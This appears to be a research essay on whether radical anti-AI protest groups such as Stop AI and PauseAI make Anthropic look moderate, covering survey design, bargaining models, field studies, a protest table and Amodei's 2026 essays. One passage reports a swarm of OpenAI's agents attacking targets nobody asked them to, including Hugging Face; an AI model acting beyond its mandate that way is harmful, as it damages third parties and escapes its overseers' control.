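All three articles need to describe the dangers of AI in the same words. Otherwise, people who read about a protest group might rate the company differently simply because they had read more about those dangers. The two articles about rejectionists should also say that the group opposes even developers with a reputation for safety.

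Everyone would then read, in random order, equally long descriptions of a frontier developer that publishes safety policies and a campaign group that wants mandatory safety tests. Both would have invented names so that they are equally unfamiliar. A second experiment could use Anthropic's real name to test whether any effect remains when people already have opinions about the developer.

Participants would rate both organisations on how extreme each seems, how much they trust it and how much they support it. Ideally, they would also rate a developer with no particular reputation for safety. If that developer gained as much as the cautious one, the rejectionists would be helping the whole industry, not just the cautious developer.

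The M25 questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, offers a model for questions about policy. Participants rated their support for specific government actions on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". An AI version could ask about mandatory testing and a halt to frontier development. Because people can express support without giving anything up, the researchers should also offer participants a small bonus that they can keep or donate to the campaign group. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) likewise examined support for climate action that required people to give something up. There is no equally natural test of support for a company, but researchers could offer participants a link to its job listings and count how many open it.

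The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect where none exists, and want an 80 percent chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Detecting an effect like those Simpson and colleagues found (*d* = 0.15) requires about 700 people per article, or 2,100 in all. Detecting an effect half that size would require four times as many people. If the researchers treat each rejectionist article as a separate test of the argument, they should use a stricter threshold of 2.5 percent for each, which requires about 850 people per article.

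Showing that the company gains *more* than the campaign group is harder. If the company gained 0.15 and the campaign group 0.05, detecting the difference of 0.10 would take about 1,570 people per article, or 4,700 altogether, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between people's ratings of the two organisations. A weaker correlation would require more people. The larger sample is worth paying for because the argument is about which organisation gains more.

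The researchers should decide in advance how to interpret the results. The table compares each article about rejectionists with the article that mentions no group.

| Support for the company | Support for the campaign group | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises clearly less, stays level or falls | Supports the argument, if the company also seems less extreme |
| Rises | Rises as much or more | Rejectionists help the company, but they help its moderate critics at least as much |
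| Stays level | Rises | Counts against the argument; this is an ordinary positive radical flank effect |
| Falls | Any result | Counts against the argument; association or the protesters' accusations outweigh any contrast |

"Stays level" should mean more than a failure to find an effect. With 700 people per article, an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a gain of about 0.10. Researchers who think a gain that small matters would need a larger sample before rejecting the argument.

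A second survey of the same people a week later would show whether any contrast lasts, or whether they start to associate the company with the protesters as they forget the details. If only the article about blocked entrances helped the company, the argument would raise concern about Stop AI but not about PauseAI. If reading about the lawful group helped it equally, the finding about tactics would not apply to AI, and peaceful campaigns for a halt could be helping the company too.

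## Working out who gains: the company or the moderate campaigners

A survey can show whether a company looks better beside its radical opponents, but radicals can also change the terms of the bargains between companies and campaign groups without changing anybody's opinion. Researchers in economics and management have modelled this bargaining and looked for its effects on dams, office suppliers and discount stores. Their work gives some support to both sides of the argument about Anthropic. A firm with a responsible reputation tends to suffer less from radicals than its rivals do, but it is often the moderate campaigners who gain from the pressure.

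### A game with two activists and two firms

*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) models an invented dispute over internet privacy. Two companies, Adcom and Tracker, can each earn $100 by identifying internet users for advertisers. Adcom, a self-regulating firm, already has a basic privacy policy, which costs it $10, and its mission statement mentions privacy as well as profit. Tracker has no policy and cares only about profit.

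Two activist groups want both firms to protect privacy better. PrivacyPlus is cooperative and endorses a firm that works with it. Stryker is confrontational and threatens a damaging hacking campaign. The game has four steps:

1. PrivacyPlus decides whether to give Stryker money for a bigger campaign. In another version, Stryker asks for the money.
2. Each firm, knowing how much harm the campaign would do, offers PrivacyPlus a new privacy policy. The size of the offer is the profit that the firm would give up.
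3. PrivacyPlus picks one firm. That firm adopts the policy it offered, gains an endorsement worth $20 and escapes Stryker's campaign.
4. Stryker attacks the other firm, which gives in and adopts a policy that costs it as much as the campaign threatened to.

Suppose the endorsement is worth $20 to a firm and the campaign would cost it $30. A firm that wins the endorsement with an offer of *x* ends up with 20 − *x*, and the loser ends up with −30. Each firm will outbid the other as long as winning is better than losing, so the offers rise until 20 − *x* = −30, or *x* = $50. In general, the offer equals the value of the endorsement (*r*) plus the harm from the campaign (*h*). If the campaign would cost $45 or $52, the offers rise to $65 or $72.

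If PrivacyPlus has no favourite, the firm it picks ends up no better off than the firm Stryker attacks. PrivacyPlus collects everything the chosen firm saves by avoiding Stryker, plus the value of the endorsement, so Adcom gains nothing from its good reputation.

That changes if PrivacyPlus prefers one of the firms. Baron, Neale and Rao represent the preference as a bonus, *b*, that PrivacyPlus adds to Adcom's offer when it compares the two. The firms do not know the exact bonus, only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. Each firm's best offer is then

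offer = *r* + ⅔ × (harm to this firm) + ⅓ × (harm to the other firm) − discount

The discount is (2*b*max − *b*min)/3 for Adcom and (*b*max − 2*b*min)/3 for Tracker. The harm to the other firm also matters, because a competitor that fears more harm bids more. If PrivacyPlus leans towards Adcom on average, Adcom has the larger discount. Adcom can then offer less than Tracker and still win more than half the time when both firms face the same threat.

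### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a campaign group will endorse either a cautious developer or its rival, and the endorsement is worth $20 million. The group's preference ranges from $3 million in the rival's favour to $9 million in the cautious developer's favour, with an average of $3 million in the cautious developer's favour. This gives the cautious developer a discount of $7 million and the rival a discount of $5 million. If rejectionists threaten each developer with $30 million of harm, the cautious developer offers 20 + 20 + 10 − 7 = $43 million.

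The table compares four situations. All its numbers are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | No rejectionists | Equal threats | Lighter threat to the cautious developer | Heavier threat to the cautious developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to cautious developer / rival | 0 / 0 | 30 / 30 | 18 / 30 | 42 / 30 |
| Offer from cautious developer / rival | 13 / 15 | 43 / 45 | 35 / 41 | 51 / 49 |
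| Chance that the group picks the cautious developer | 58% | 58% | 25% | 92% |
| Cautious developer's average result | +4 | −26 | −17 | −32 |
| Rival's average result | +2 | −28 | −23 | −30 |
| Average offer the group accepts | 14 | 44 | 40 | 51 |

Equal threats make both developers $30 million worse off and the campaign group $30 million better off. The cautious developer benefits from its reputation, but the rejectionists don't increase that benefit. It stays $2 million ahead of its rival, as it would be without them.

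A lighter threat widens the cautious developer's lead over its rival to $6 million. The rejectionists now help it against that rival, although it would still prefer that they did not exist. A heavier threat puts it behind its rival. The campaign group then nearly always picks the cautious developer, but only because the developer has bid so much to escape the threat. A partnership with moderate campaigners is therefore poor evidence that a company is benefiting from the radicals.

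In general, the cautious developer's lead equals a third of the extra threat to its rival plus two thirds of the group's average preference. It keeps a lead unless the threat to it exceeds the threat to its rival by more than twice that preference, which is $6 million here.

A lead over rivals could still matter for the argument about Anthropic, because developers compete for the same engineers and customers. A company that loses less than the others may grow at their expense, but the model leaves out that competition.

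### What people did when they played it

Baron, Neale and Rao recruited people online to play the four roles and kept 837 usable responses. They combined the participants' choices afterwards in 120,000 simulated games for each version, rather than having participants play against each other live.

People who played PrivacyPlus chose between random offers that were equally generous on average, and 69 percent of them chose Adcom. Adcom players seem to have expected this. When both firms faced the same threat, Adcom players offered about $2 less than Tracker players, and Adcom still won 67 to 70 percent of the simulated games.

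When the confrontational players could set a separate budget for each target, they also spent less on the campaign against Adcom, about $12 compared with $21 for the one against Tracker. Adcom's average offer then fell to about $39, while Tracker's stayed near $52. As in the invented example, the smaller threat also made PrivacyPlus less likely to pick Adcom, which won only 51 to 56 percent of the time.

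All this fits the claim that a self-regulating firm benefits. But both firms also offered PrivacyPlus more as the threat grew, which fits the opposite claim that moderates benefit. The offers were $8 to $14 below the theoretical $50, $65 and $72, so PrivacyPlus did not get quite all of the benefit.

Many participants saw that the radicals were useful to the moderates. About two thirds of those who played PrivacyPlus gave Stryker some of their own money. The first $10 benefited even a selfish group, because it raised the campaign's harm, and therefore the offers, by $15. A second $10 added only $7, so it was worthwhile only for players who also counted the $7 that Stryker would extract from its target. Donors can also fund both radicals and moderates without any contact between the groups. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the confrontational Rainforest Action Network and more than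 $100,000 each to several other environmental groups, including the cooperative Environmental Defense Fund.

The experiment gives little support to contrast as the explanation. Participants' ratings of how extreme the two activist groups seemed did not reliably predict which firm they endorsed or how much they gave Stryker. Participants who expected to win a strong privacy policy were more likely to pick Adcom, perhaps because a firm with some privacy policy seemed easier to persuade.

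The participants earned between $1.00 and $1.50 for a few minutes' work, and probably few of them had ever run a campaign. Baron, Neale and Rao describe the experiment as a way to measure behaviours like favouritism, not as a test of their theory. The instructions mentioned Adcom's mission and existing policy only once. A small sign of responsibility may be enough to win favour, or the participants may have had little other information to judge by.

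### Where AI does not fit the model

A firm can settle its dispute with Stryker by providing better privacy, but rejectionists want frontier development to end, and a developer cannot concede that and remain a frontier developer. An endorsement from moderate campaigners also would not keep Stop AI from blocking a company's doors. Baron, Neale and Rao accept that the more radical activists may ignore such an endorsement. Anthropic has less reason to offer moderates anything if their endorsement does not protect it from radicals, so they would gain less than PrivacyPlus does.

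Baron's earlier model, in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (2012), includes a cooperative activist and a confrontational one. If firms would reject the confrontational activist's demands, the cooperative activist chooses to work with a socially responsible firm, and the confrontational activist then campaigns against a profit-maximizing one. If the threat is strong enough to make firms give in, the cooperative activist has no preference about which firm it works with. AI developers have not agreed to stop, so the model implies that moderates should work with Anthropic while rejectionists protest mainly against its competitors.

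Both models also assume that a threat works by being costly, but a demand can fail because people resent it. In *Moderate vs. Radical NGOs*, Espinosa and Treich (2021) gave participants in France one of two texts about harm to farm animals, while a control group read nothing. One text ended with a call for better conditions and less meat, and the other with a call to stop using animals altogether. Participants could then donate to an animal charity, sign two petitions and subscribe to a newsletter about plant-based food.

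Both texts weakened people's justifications for eating meat, but neither made them do more for animals. People who read the radical text may even have done less. According to Faunalytics' *Moderate Vs. Radical Messaging In NGOs*, a summary of the research, the radical text's effect on beliefs raised pro-animal action by 1.4 percent, but resentment at the message lowered it by 7.8 percent. For the moderate text, a rise of 2.2 percent and a fall of 1.7 percent nearly cancelled out. The evidence of resentment is weak, because the study had only 307 participants, mostly in their early twenties, and the result met only a lenient standard of statistical significance.

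A moderate group might ask for several of the actions offered in the experiment, such as a donation to an animal-protection charity. If people react to calls for an AI halt in the same way, rejectionists could reduce donations to moderate campaigners while people keep using Claude. Anthropic would benefit, but so would OpenAI, and neither would need to look moderate. No participant read both texts, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a moderate request that follows a radical one.

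### Hydropower and the freedom of regulators

Radicals can help or harm moderates depending on how much freedom officials have. Grandy and Hiatt (2023), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, studied 778 applications for US hydropower licences from 1987 to 2019. Some opponents filed formal objections, which Grandy and Hiatt count as moderate tactics. Others held protests, often to demand that regulators refuse a licence. About 12 percent of the applications faced both objections and protests at some point.

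A federal commission issues the licences, but a state can delay one or add conditions. Some states leave these decisions largely to their regulators' discretion, while others limit that discretion by law. Grandy and Hiatt measured regulators' discretion by the number and severity of state laws that protect private property from regulation.

Where regulators had more discretion than the median, the combination of protests and objections made the company's wait for a licence 90 percent longer, adding 1,526 days to an average of 1,695. Where they had less discretion, the combination made the wait 33 percent shorter, or about 560 days.

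Grandy and Hiatt explain the reversal by looking at who gets blamed. Regulators who are free to decide have their own reputations to protect, and they can calm a protest by giving the moderates some of what they ask for. Regulators with little freedom can blame the politicians who wrote the law. Those politicians can then dismiss both the moderates and the protesters as extremists, as some did with mainstream anti-abortion groups after radicals burned down clinics.

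The delay is better documented than the saving. Only 187 applications fell in the low-discretion group, and if protests were as common there as elsewhere, about two dozen of those applications faced both tactics. Protesters also chose their targets and may have picked projects that were unusual in other ways. But the pattern was the same when Grandy and Hiatt measured discretion by how many state agencies shared the decision. Across all applications, combining the tactics had no clear effect, so a study that ignored discretion would have missed both results.

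This means companies can gain from radicals without looking reasonable. The dam builders in low-discretion states benefited because officials could ignore the moderates, and the most careful builder had no special advantage. An AI law that lets a regulator judge each new model might strengthen the position of moderate campaigners when rejectionists protest. Their position might be weaker under a law that allows intervention only on a few narrow grounds.

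### Companies that choose their moderates

Staples, the American office supplies chain, is a common example of a company that turned to moderates under pressure. The Rainforest Action Network organised protests and a boycott because Staples bought from companies destroying forests in Indonesia. According to Grandy and Hiatt, Staples then chose to work with the Environmental Defense Fund, whose moderate tactics made it an acceptable partner.

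Baron, Neale and Rao, whom Grandy and Hiatt cite for the case, name Greenpeace as the partner instead. They write that Staples had stopped buying from a paper company accused of deforestation, resumed after the supplier agreed to a forest pledge, and worked with Greenpeace to monitor the pledge. The Rainforest Action Network kept protesting at Staples shops. The two accounts may describe different episodes. In both, an independent group gained influence over the company, and even a group as known for confrontation as Greenpeace could do so while a more confrontational one was protesting. Neither account compares Staples with a similar chain that escaped the protests, so Staples might have sought a partner without them.

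Citigroup responded differently when the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against it for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. It eventually joined three other banks to set up the Equator Principles, a code for such projects, and a decade later 80 banks in 34 countries followed the code. By setting this up themselves, the banks had become the moderates. An AI developer that answers its critics by writing its own safety policy can likewise present a compromise without first paying an outside group for approval.

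### What Target learned from protests against Walmart

A company may also benefit when activists attack its competitor. Yue, Rao and Ingram (2013), in *Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations*, compared Walmart and Target, the two largest American discount retailers. Between 1998 and 2008, Walmart proposed 2,049 new stores, faced 805 protests and opened 1,234 stores. Target proposed 1,110, faced 74 protests and opened 1,046. That is about 39 protests per 100 proposals for Walmart and 7 for Target.

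Press reports credited Target's better image. Yue and colleagues suspected that Target had also learned where to build by watching what happened to Walmart, which usually arrived first. They examined what the protesters claimed and where Target later proposed stores.

Target was more likely to propose a store near places where people had protested against Walmart in particular, and less likely to where they had protested against big-box stores in general. It also avoided places where local groups had led the protests, but protests led by unions made no clear difference. Yue and colleagues think Target saw union protests as a sign of the union's national priorities and local protests as a sign of what its future customers wanted.

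The findings about local groups are firmer than those about the protesters' claims. When Yue and colleagues looked only at places with at least one protest against Walmart and included all the factors together, the effect of the claims was no longer statistically significant. When they used all the places in their data, the effect remained for attacks on Walmart in particular. The data also cover Target's decisions, not shoppers' opinions, so they show a company using protests as market research but not whether its reputation improved.

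Most rejectionists attack frontier AI as a whole, which is closer to a campaign against big-box stores than to one against Walmart. If investors and customers interpret those protests as Target did, they would see all AI companies as risky. Anthropic would have more to gain from a protest against something only OpenAI had done.

### When the company collects the benefit

Taken together, the models and field studies suggest that Anthropic would gain more than moderate campaigners under three conditions.

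The company can gain from radical opposition only if people see it as part of the cause. PrivacyPlus and Stryker both favoured Adcom because it seemed to share some of their aims, and Target could profit from attacks on Walmart only where protesters had not condemned stores of its kind. The company would not have this advantage if people saw it as just another AI developer.

The company also gains only if there is no strong independent group in the middle. PrivacyPlus could make the firms compete for its approval, and it could demand more the more they feared Stryker. Citigroup and its partners avoided this by writing a code themselves. If moderate campaigners are well known and have a credible proposal, they can claim the middle ground and use the rejectionists' pressure to ask for more.

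Finally, rejectionists have to attack the company less than they attack its rivals. Otherwise, their pressure adds nothing to whatever lead the company's reputation already gives it. This condition is the easiest to check, because protests happen at known times and places.

### Where the AI protests took place

In their first two years, the protesters did not target Anthropic. PauseAI's list of protests from May 2023 to February 2024 includes protests against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Many of the others targeted governments, including one at the British AI summit at Bletchley Park. In June 2025, PauseAI held what was then its biggest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments.

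Morgan (2026) reports in UnHerd that in September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had just left Stop AI, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters and went on hunger strike for 30 days. He called on its managers and employees to stop immediately. A few days after he began, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded.

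The London march of February 2026 is the best recent evidence that protesters still spare Anthropic. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people at the peak walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Anthropic was not on the route. But PauseAI (2026) said the marchers wanted the chief executives of the leading AI companies in general to support a pause, and the route stayed around King's Cross, so Anthropic may have been left out for convenience. The protesters whom Transformer's reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had not been following it, although it was in the headlines that week and might have won the company some sympathy.

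Protesters in San Francisco have regularly targeted Anthropic. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) describes a march that began at its headquarters in March. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) shows another in July, with banners reading "Stop the AI race" and "AI is not inevitable". More than 100 people gathered outside the headquarters on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that they included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Some wanted Anthropic and other developers to ban the use of AI to design its own successors. According to Pho, police then formed a wall in front of the doors.

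| Date | Protest | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI, London | Google DeepMind |
| May 2023 | PauseAI, San Francisco | OpenAI |
| May 2023 | PauseAI, Brussels | Microsoft |
| February 2024 | PauseAI, San Francisco | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Stop AI blockade, three arrests | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | PauseAI, London | Google DeepMind |
| September 2025 | Reichstadter's hunger strike | **Anthropic** |
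| September 2025 | Trazzi's hunger strike | Google DeepMind |
| 2026 | A young man's hunger strike | **Anthropic** |
| February 2026 | March in London, about 300 people | OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Google |
| March 2026 | March in San Francisco, nearly 200 people | **Anthropic**, OpenAI, xAI |
| July 2026 | March in San Francisco, hundreds of people | OpenAI, **Anthropic**, Google DeepMind |
| November 2026 | Protest at Anthropic's stock-market debut, about four arrests | **Anthropic** |

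None of the six protests before September 2025 targeted Anthropic, but five of the seven since then have. Three of those seven targeted OpenAI, and three targeted Google DeepMind. The early protests fit Baron's prediction that confrontational activists leave the responsible firm alone, but the later ones do not.

The table is incomplete and probably understates the pressure on OpenAI. Stop AI says its members blocked OpenAI's front door several times, and small local protests often go unreported. The table also leaves out protests with other aims, such as the one in which Extinction Rebellion activists sprayed chalk on Meta's New York windows. Even so, three of the five protests that included Anthropic targeted it alone. Those three included two hunger strikes and a blockade, which are among the most confrontational tactics AI protesters have used.

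Anthropic may therefore have enjoyed lighter treatment while it was building its reputation, but it no longer clearly does. Under the bargaining model, losing that treatment should also end its extra advantage over its rivals. A contrast effect could instead help Anthropic, because people are more likely to compare it with the rejectionists when the rejectionists target it directly.

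## Checking whether the company presents itself as the middle

A company can compare itself with its radical opponents, without waiting for audiences to do so, by describing its critics as extremists and its own position as the sensible alternative. Philip Morris planned to do this in the 1990s, and lawsuits later made its internal documents public.

### Philip Morris and the "prohibitionists"

In 1995 Philip Morris USA began Project Sunrise, a long-term plan to keep both smoking and the company socially acceptable. Tobacco companies had usually fought the tobacco-control movement as a whole, but Philip Morris now planned to sort its opponents into moderates and extremists and to present itself as the industry's "reasonable" member.

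Joshua Slavitt, who worked on policy issues for Philip Morris, suggested offering to work with moderate groups on laws against selling cigarettes to children. If a group accepted, the company could advertise the cooperation, and the groups that stayed out would look like "prohibitionists". If a group refused, the company could question what tobacco-control advocates really wanted. Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told colleagues that just calling the advocates prohibitionists lacked credibility. He preferred to let them show it by how they reacted to the company's "reasonable solutions". Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise* quotes a blunter recommendation: "Position antis as extremists".

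These documents prove intent, but not that the plan worked. Many of the plans to publicise extremism may never have gone ahead, and none of the opinion pieces the company apparently drafted seems to have reached a newspaper. The share of Americans with a favourable view of Philip Morris did rise, from 23 percent in 1999 to 39 percent in 2000, and by 2004, 41 percent thought it more responsible than other tobacco companies. But the company was also running youth smoking prevention programmes and giving to charity, either of which could have improved its image.

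No comparable documents from Anthropic appear to be public, so anyone checking its intentions has to rely on what it publishes. Unlike Philip Morris, Anthropic draws attention to the dangers of its product.

### Reading for a contrast

Four questions help when reading a company's account of its opponents:

- Whom does it place at the extremes, and does it name them?
- Would those people recognise their own views in the description?
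- Would the company's argument still work without the comparison?
- Does the description change over time, and if so, what else changed?

Amodei published four essays in 2026 that describe where Anthropic stands.

### From "doomerism" to a "middle way"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei gives advice on how to discuss the risks of AI. His first recommendation is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and the resulting backlash polarised the issue.

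Later in the essay, Amodei rejects two opposing views about whether AI systems might turn on people. One is that this cannot happen, because companies train their models to do what humans ask. The other is that training will inevitably lead powerful models to seek power. He accepts a "more moderate and more robust version" of the second view. He argues that the danger is real, even if disaster is not inevitable, because models already behave in strange and unpredictable ways and some of that behaviour could become persistent and destructive.

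Amodei names Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as someone who holds the optimistic view, but names nobody who holds the pessimistic one. Readers therefore cannot check whether MIRI or PauseAI believes what he describes. He is more generous to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who argued 25 years earlier for giving up whole areas of technology. Amodei thinks Joy was too pessimistic, but he calls the issues Joy raised prescient and admires the compassion in his writing.

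The passage on doomerism does little for the essay's main argument. Amodei wants limited rules because the dangers are uncertain, and he could have said so without mentioning quasi-religious voices. The passage about the two views of AI behaviour is harder to remove, because he has to explain why he does not think disaster is inevitable.

The tone had changed by June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for binding regulation like that for aircraft and counts Anthropic among the "safety advocates". He denies that he warns about job losses in order to be a "prophet of doom". He also rejects the popular industry view that AI needs better marketing, because he thinks people are right to worry. He comes closest to contrasting Anthropic with radicals when he hopes that public concern will not turn into "formless anger and violence". Two months earlier, someone had tried to firebomb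 Sam Altman's home.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) makes the clearest claim to the middle. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless: "We have sought a middle way". The extremes are now two things a company might do rather than two kinds of people. He mentions "doomerism" only as something others accuse Anthropic of.

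His view of slowing down had changed even more. In January he had called "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable" and saw a path only to "slight moderation". In September he wrote, "We must slow the pace". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He still thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, and he still did not want to halt training.

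Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could be built safely. He disagrees with people who picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, but this is far milder than calling them quasi-religious.

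| 2026 | What Amodei rejects | Where he places Anthropic or himself | What he says about slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | "Doomerism"; denial of the risks | A "more moderate" pessimism | Substantial slowing is "untenable" |
| June | Leaving AI largely unregulated; "formless anger and violence" | Among the safety advocates | Government should be able to block unsafe models |
| September | Not building AI; building it too fast | "A middle way" | "We must slow the pace", without halting |
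| November | Stopping or pausing; seeing the risk as fixed | Building carefully, at a slower pace | A pause is "infeasible and undesirable" |

Over the year, Amodei's middle position moved towards the rejectionists, and he became more polite about people who fear AI more than he does. Meanwhile, Anthropic became a regular target of protests. If the company wanted to use these opponents as a foil, it would have had more reason to attack them in the autumn than in January.

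The change also has a less flattering explanation. In January, by Amodei's own account, the opportunities of AI were driving political decisions and the risks were out of fashion, so a company that warned about the risks could easily have been mistaken for a doomer. By June he was describing a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI, and Anthropic had less need to distance itself from doomers. On this reading, the January passage was mainly meant to keep Anthropic from being grouped with them, rather than to make it look good by comparison.

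### Critics of the middle position

The best-known attack on the January essay is *On The Adolescence of Technology* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. He accuses Amodei of trying to look like "a sensible middle ground" through "asymmetric bothsidesism". Criticising two sides evenly is misleading if one is much closer to the truth, and Mowshowitz thinks the people who worry more than Amodei are closer. He also blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He says that if anyone sounds religious, it is the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone".

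Mowshowitz adds that Amodei misdescribes the pessimists. Amodei writes that their argument assumes an AI with a single, narrow goal. Yudkowsky had already answered this objection. He says he uses examples with one goal because they are easier to explain, but an AI that wanted a hundred things would be just as dangerous. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with many goals would still have reason to seek it. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies avoid naming the critics they caricature so that they can deny having meant anyone. Amodei's essay gives this claim some support, since it names LeCun but no pessimist. But Mowshowitz concedes that some campaigners overreached, and he thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was a mistake.

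Other critics object to the middle position itself, however politely Amodei puts it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Slowing to 50 might be a compromise between 90 and stopping, but the car could still go over the edge. Häggström later decided that slowing to 85 better matched what Anthropic was offering. Amodei would presumably answer that drivers in other countries will not stop, and that slowing down gives him time to find the edge.

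The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause but does not fit Amodei's description of doomers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. He calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less angry than he was in January. He agrees with Amodei on state laws and legal liability but still considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

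Critics also complain that a moderate position is good for business. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning that it protects Anthropic from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not want AI companies to regulate themselves. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market debut. Both mention that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly welcomed the September essay. If its rivals adopt the same language, Anthropic may find it harder to stand out as the moderate company.

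### People who repeated the framing

Some readers accepted the comparison. Mowshowitz links to a summary of the January essay that presents Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. The summary has about three million views, which is the most direct sign that the framing spread, although nobody knows how many viewers agreed with it.

Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) places the AI companies between "accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and "doomers", with OpenAI, Meta and Google closer to the accelerationists than Anthropic is. Yet most of the article compares Anthropic with OpenAI and its investors, and the doomers mainly mark the far end of the scale. A reader who finished it thinking well of Anthropic could have been influenced by the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, which had nothing to do with the rejectionists.

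The legal scholar Kevin Frazier took the framing further than Amodei had. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), he repeats the warning about doomerism with approval and looks forward to moving past "doomer-driven reactionary laws". One of his examples of poor regulation is proposals in Utah and Washington to make AI companion apps remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine, a far milder measure than halting frontier AI. He also criticises laws that apply only to companies above a certain revenue, a feature of the Californian and New York laws that Anthropic supported.

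Frazier even treats lawmakers' questions about the imminent loss of entire jobs as a sign of doomerism. Amodei himself predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Whoever introduces a label like "doomer" cannot control whom it is applied to once others use it, and here it was applied to supporters of modest rules and nearly to Anthropic.

### Why the words prove little about intent

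The simplest explanation for Amodei's essays is that he believes them. He was already rejecting both extremes in 2023, and Mowshowitz, despite his objections, calls the January essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". The change in September also fits what Amodei wrote in January, that much stronger action might become necessary if better evidence of danger appeared. In September he explained what evidence had persuaded him. Stewart replies that Anthropic had promised more in 2023, when it said it would assume the worst until it had enough evidence to the contrary. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's caution, but the company could have lowered its standards without planning to exploit anyone.

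Amodei also attacks the other side. He calls it "absurd to shrug" at the dangers, accuses many American policymakers of denying them and says some AI companies have been disturbingly negligent about sexualised images of children. These attacks risked offending people who, unlike the rejectionists, have power over Anthropic. That makes them less likely to be for show, though a company interested only in looking moderate could also criticise both sides.

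Almost everyone in this dispute can point to somebody more extreme. PauseAI US did so when it announced that it had never worked with Stop AI. Few people would take that as proof that PauseAI US planned to benefit from Stop AI's blockades.

The phrase "a middle way" is weak evidence that a company is trying to exploit the contrast with radicals. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is. If 95 percent of companies trying to exploit the contrast would use such a phrase, and 80 percent of the others would too, reading it should raise the reader's estimate to only about 54 percent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). A memo like Slavitt's is much stronger evidence. If 20 percent of the companies trying to exploit the contrast had one in their files, and 1 percent of the others did, finding one would raise the estimate from 50 percent to about 95 percent. These percentages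 are invented, but they reflect a real difference between the two kinds of evidence, since sincere and calculating moderates tend to use the same words in public and only the calculating ones are likely to write such a memo.

Comparing what Anthropic tells different audiences in the same month would provide better public evidence. If it criticised doomers to investors and legislators but praised them to safety researchers it hoped to hire, its statements would be less likely to be sincere.

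### How this bears on the five claims

None of the five claims requires Anthropic to want a contrast. Someone who sees a blockade on the news may find the company reasonable even if Amodei has never mentioned the protesters. A company can also seek a contrast and gain nothing, so a leaked memo would show its motives but not whether the rejectionists help it.

The essays and commentary mostly concern the first claim, that audiences compare the company with rejectionists. Amodei invited the comparison in January, and some writers repeated it to large audiences. This makes the claim more plausible for people who follow AI closely, but it is little evidence about people who have never heard of doomers.

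There is less evidence on whether the comparison makes Anthropic look more moderate. Frazier approved of Amodei's essay, while Mowshowitz disliked the passages that drew the contrast. Both already had firm views on AI. The January passage also concerns what radicals say and demand, not the disruptive tactics that helped moderates in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

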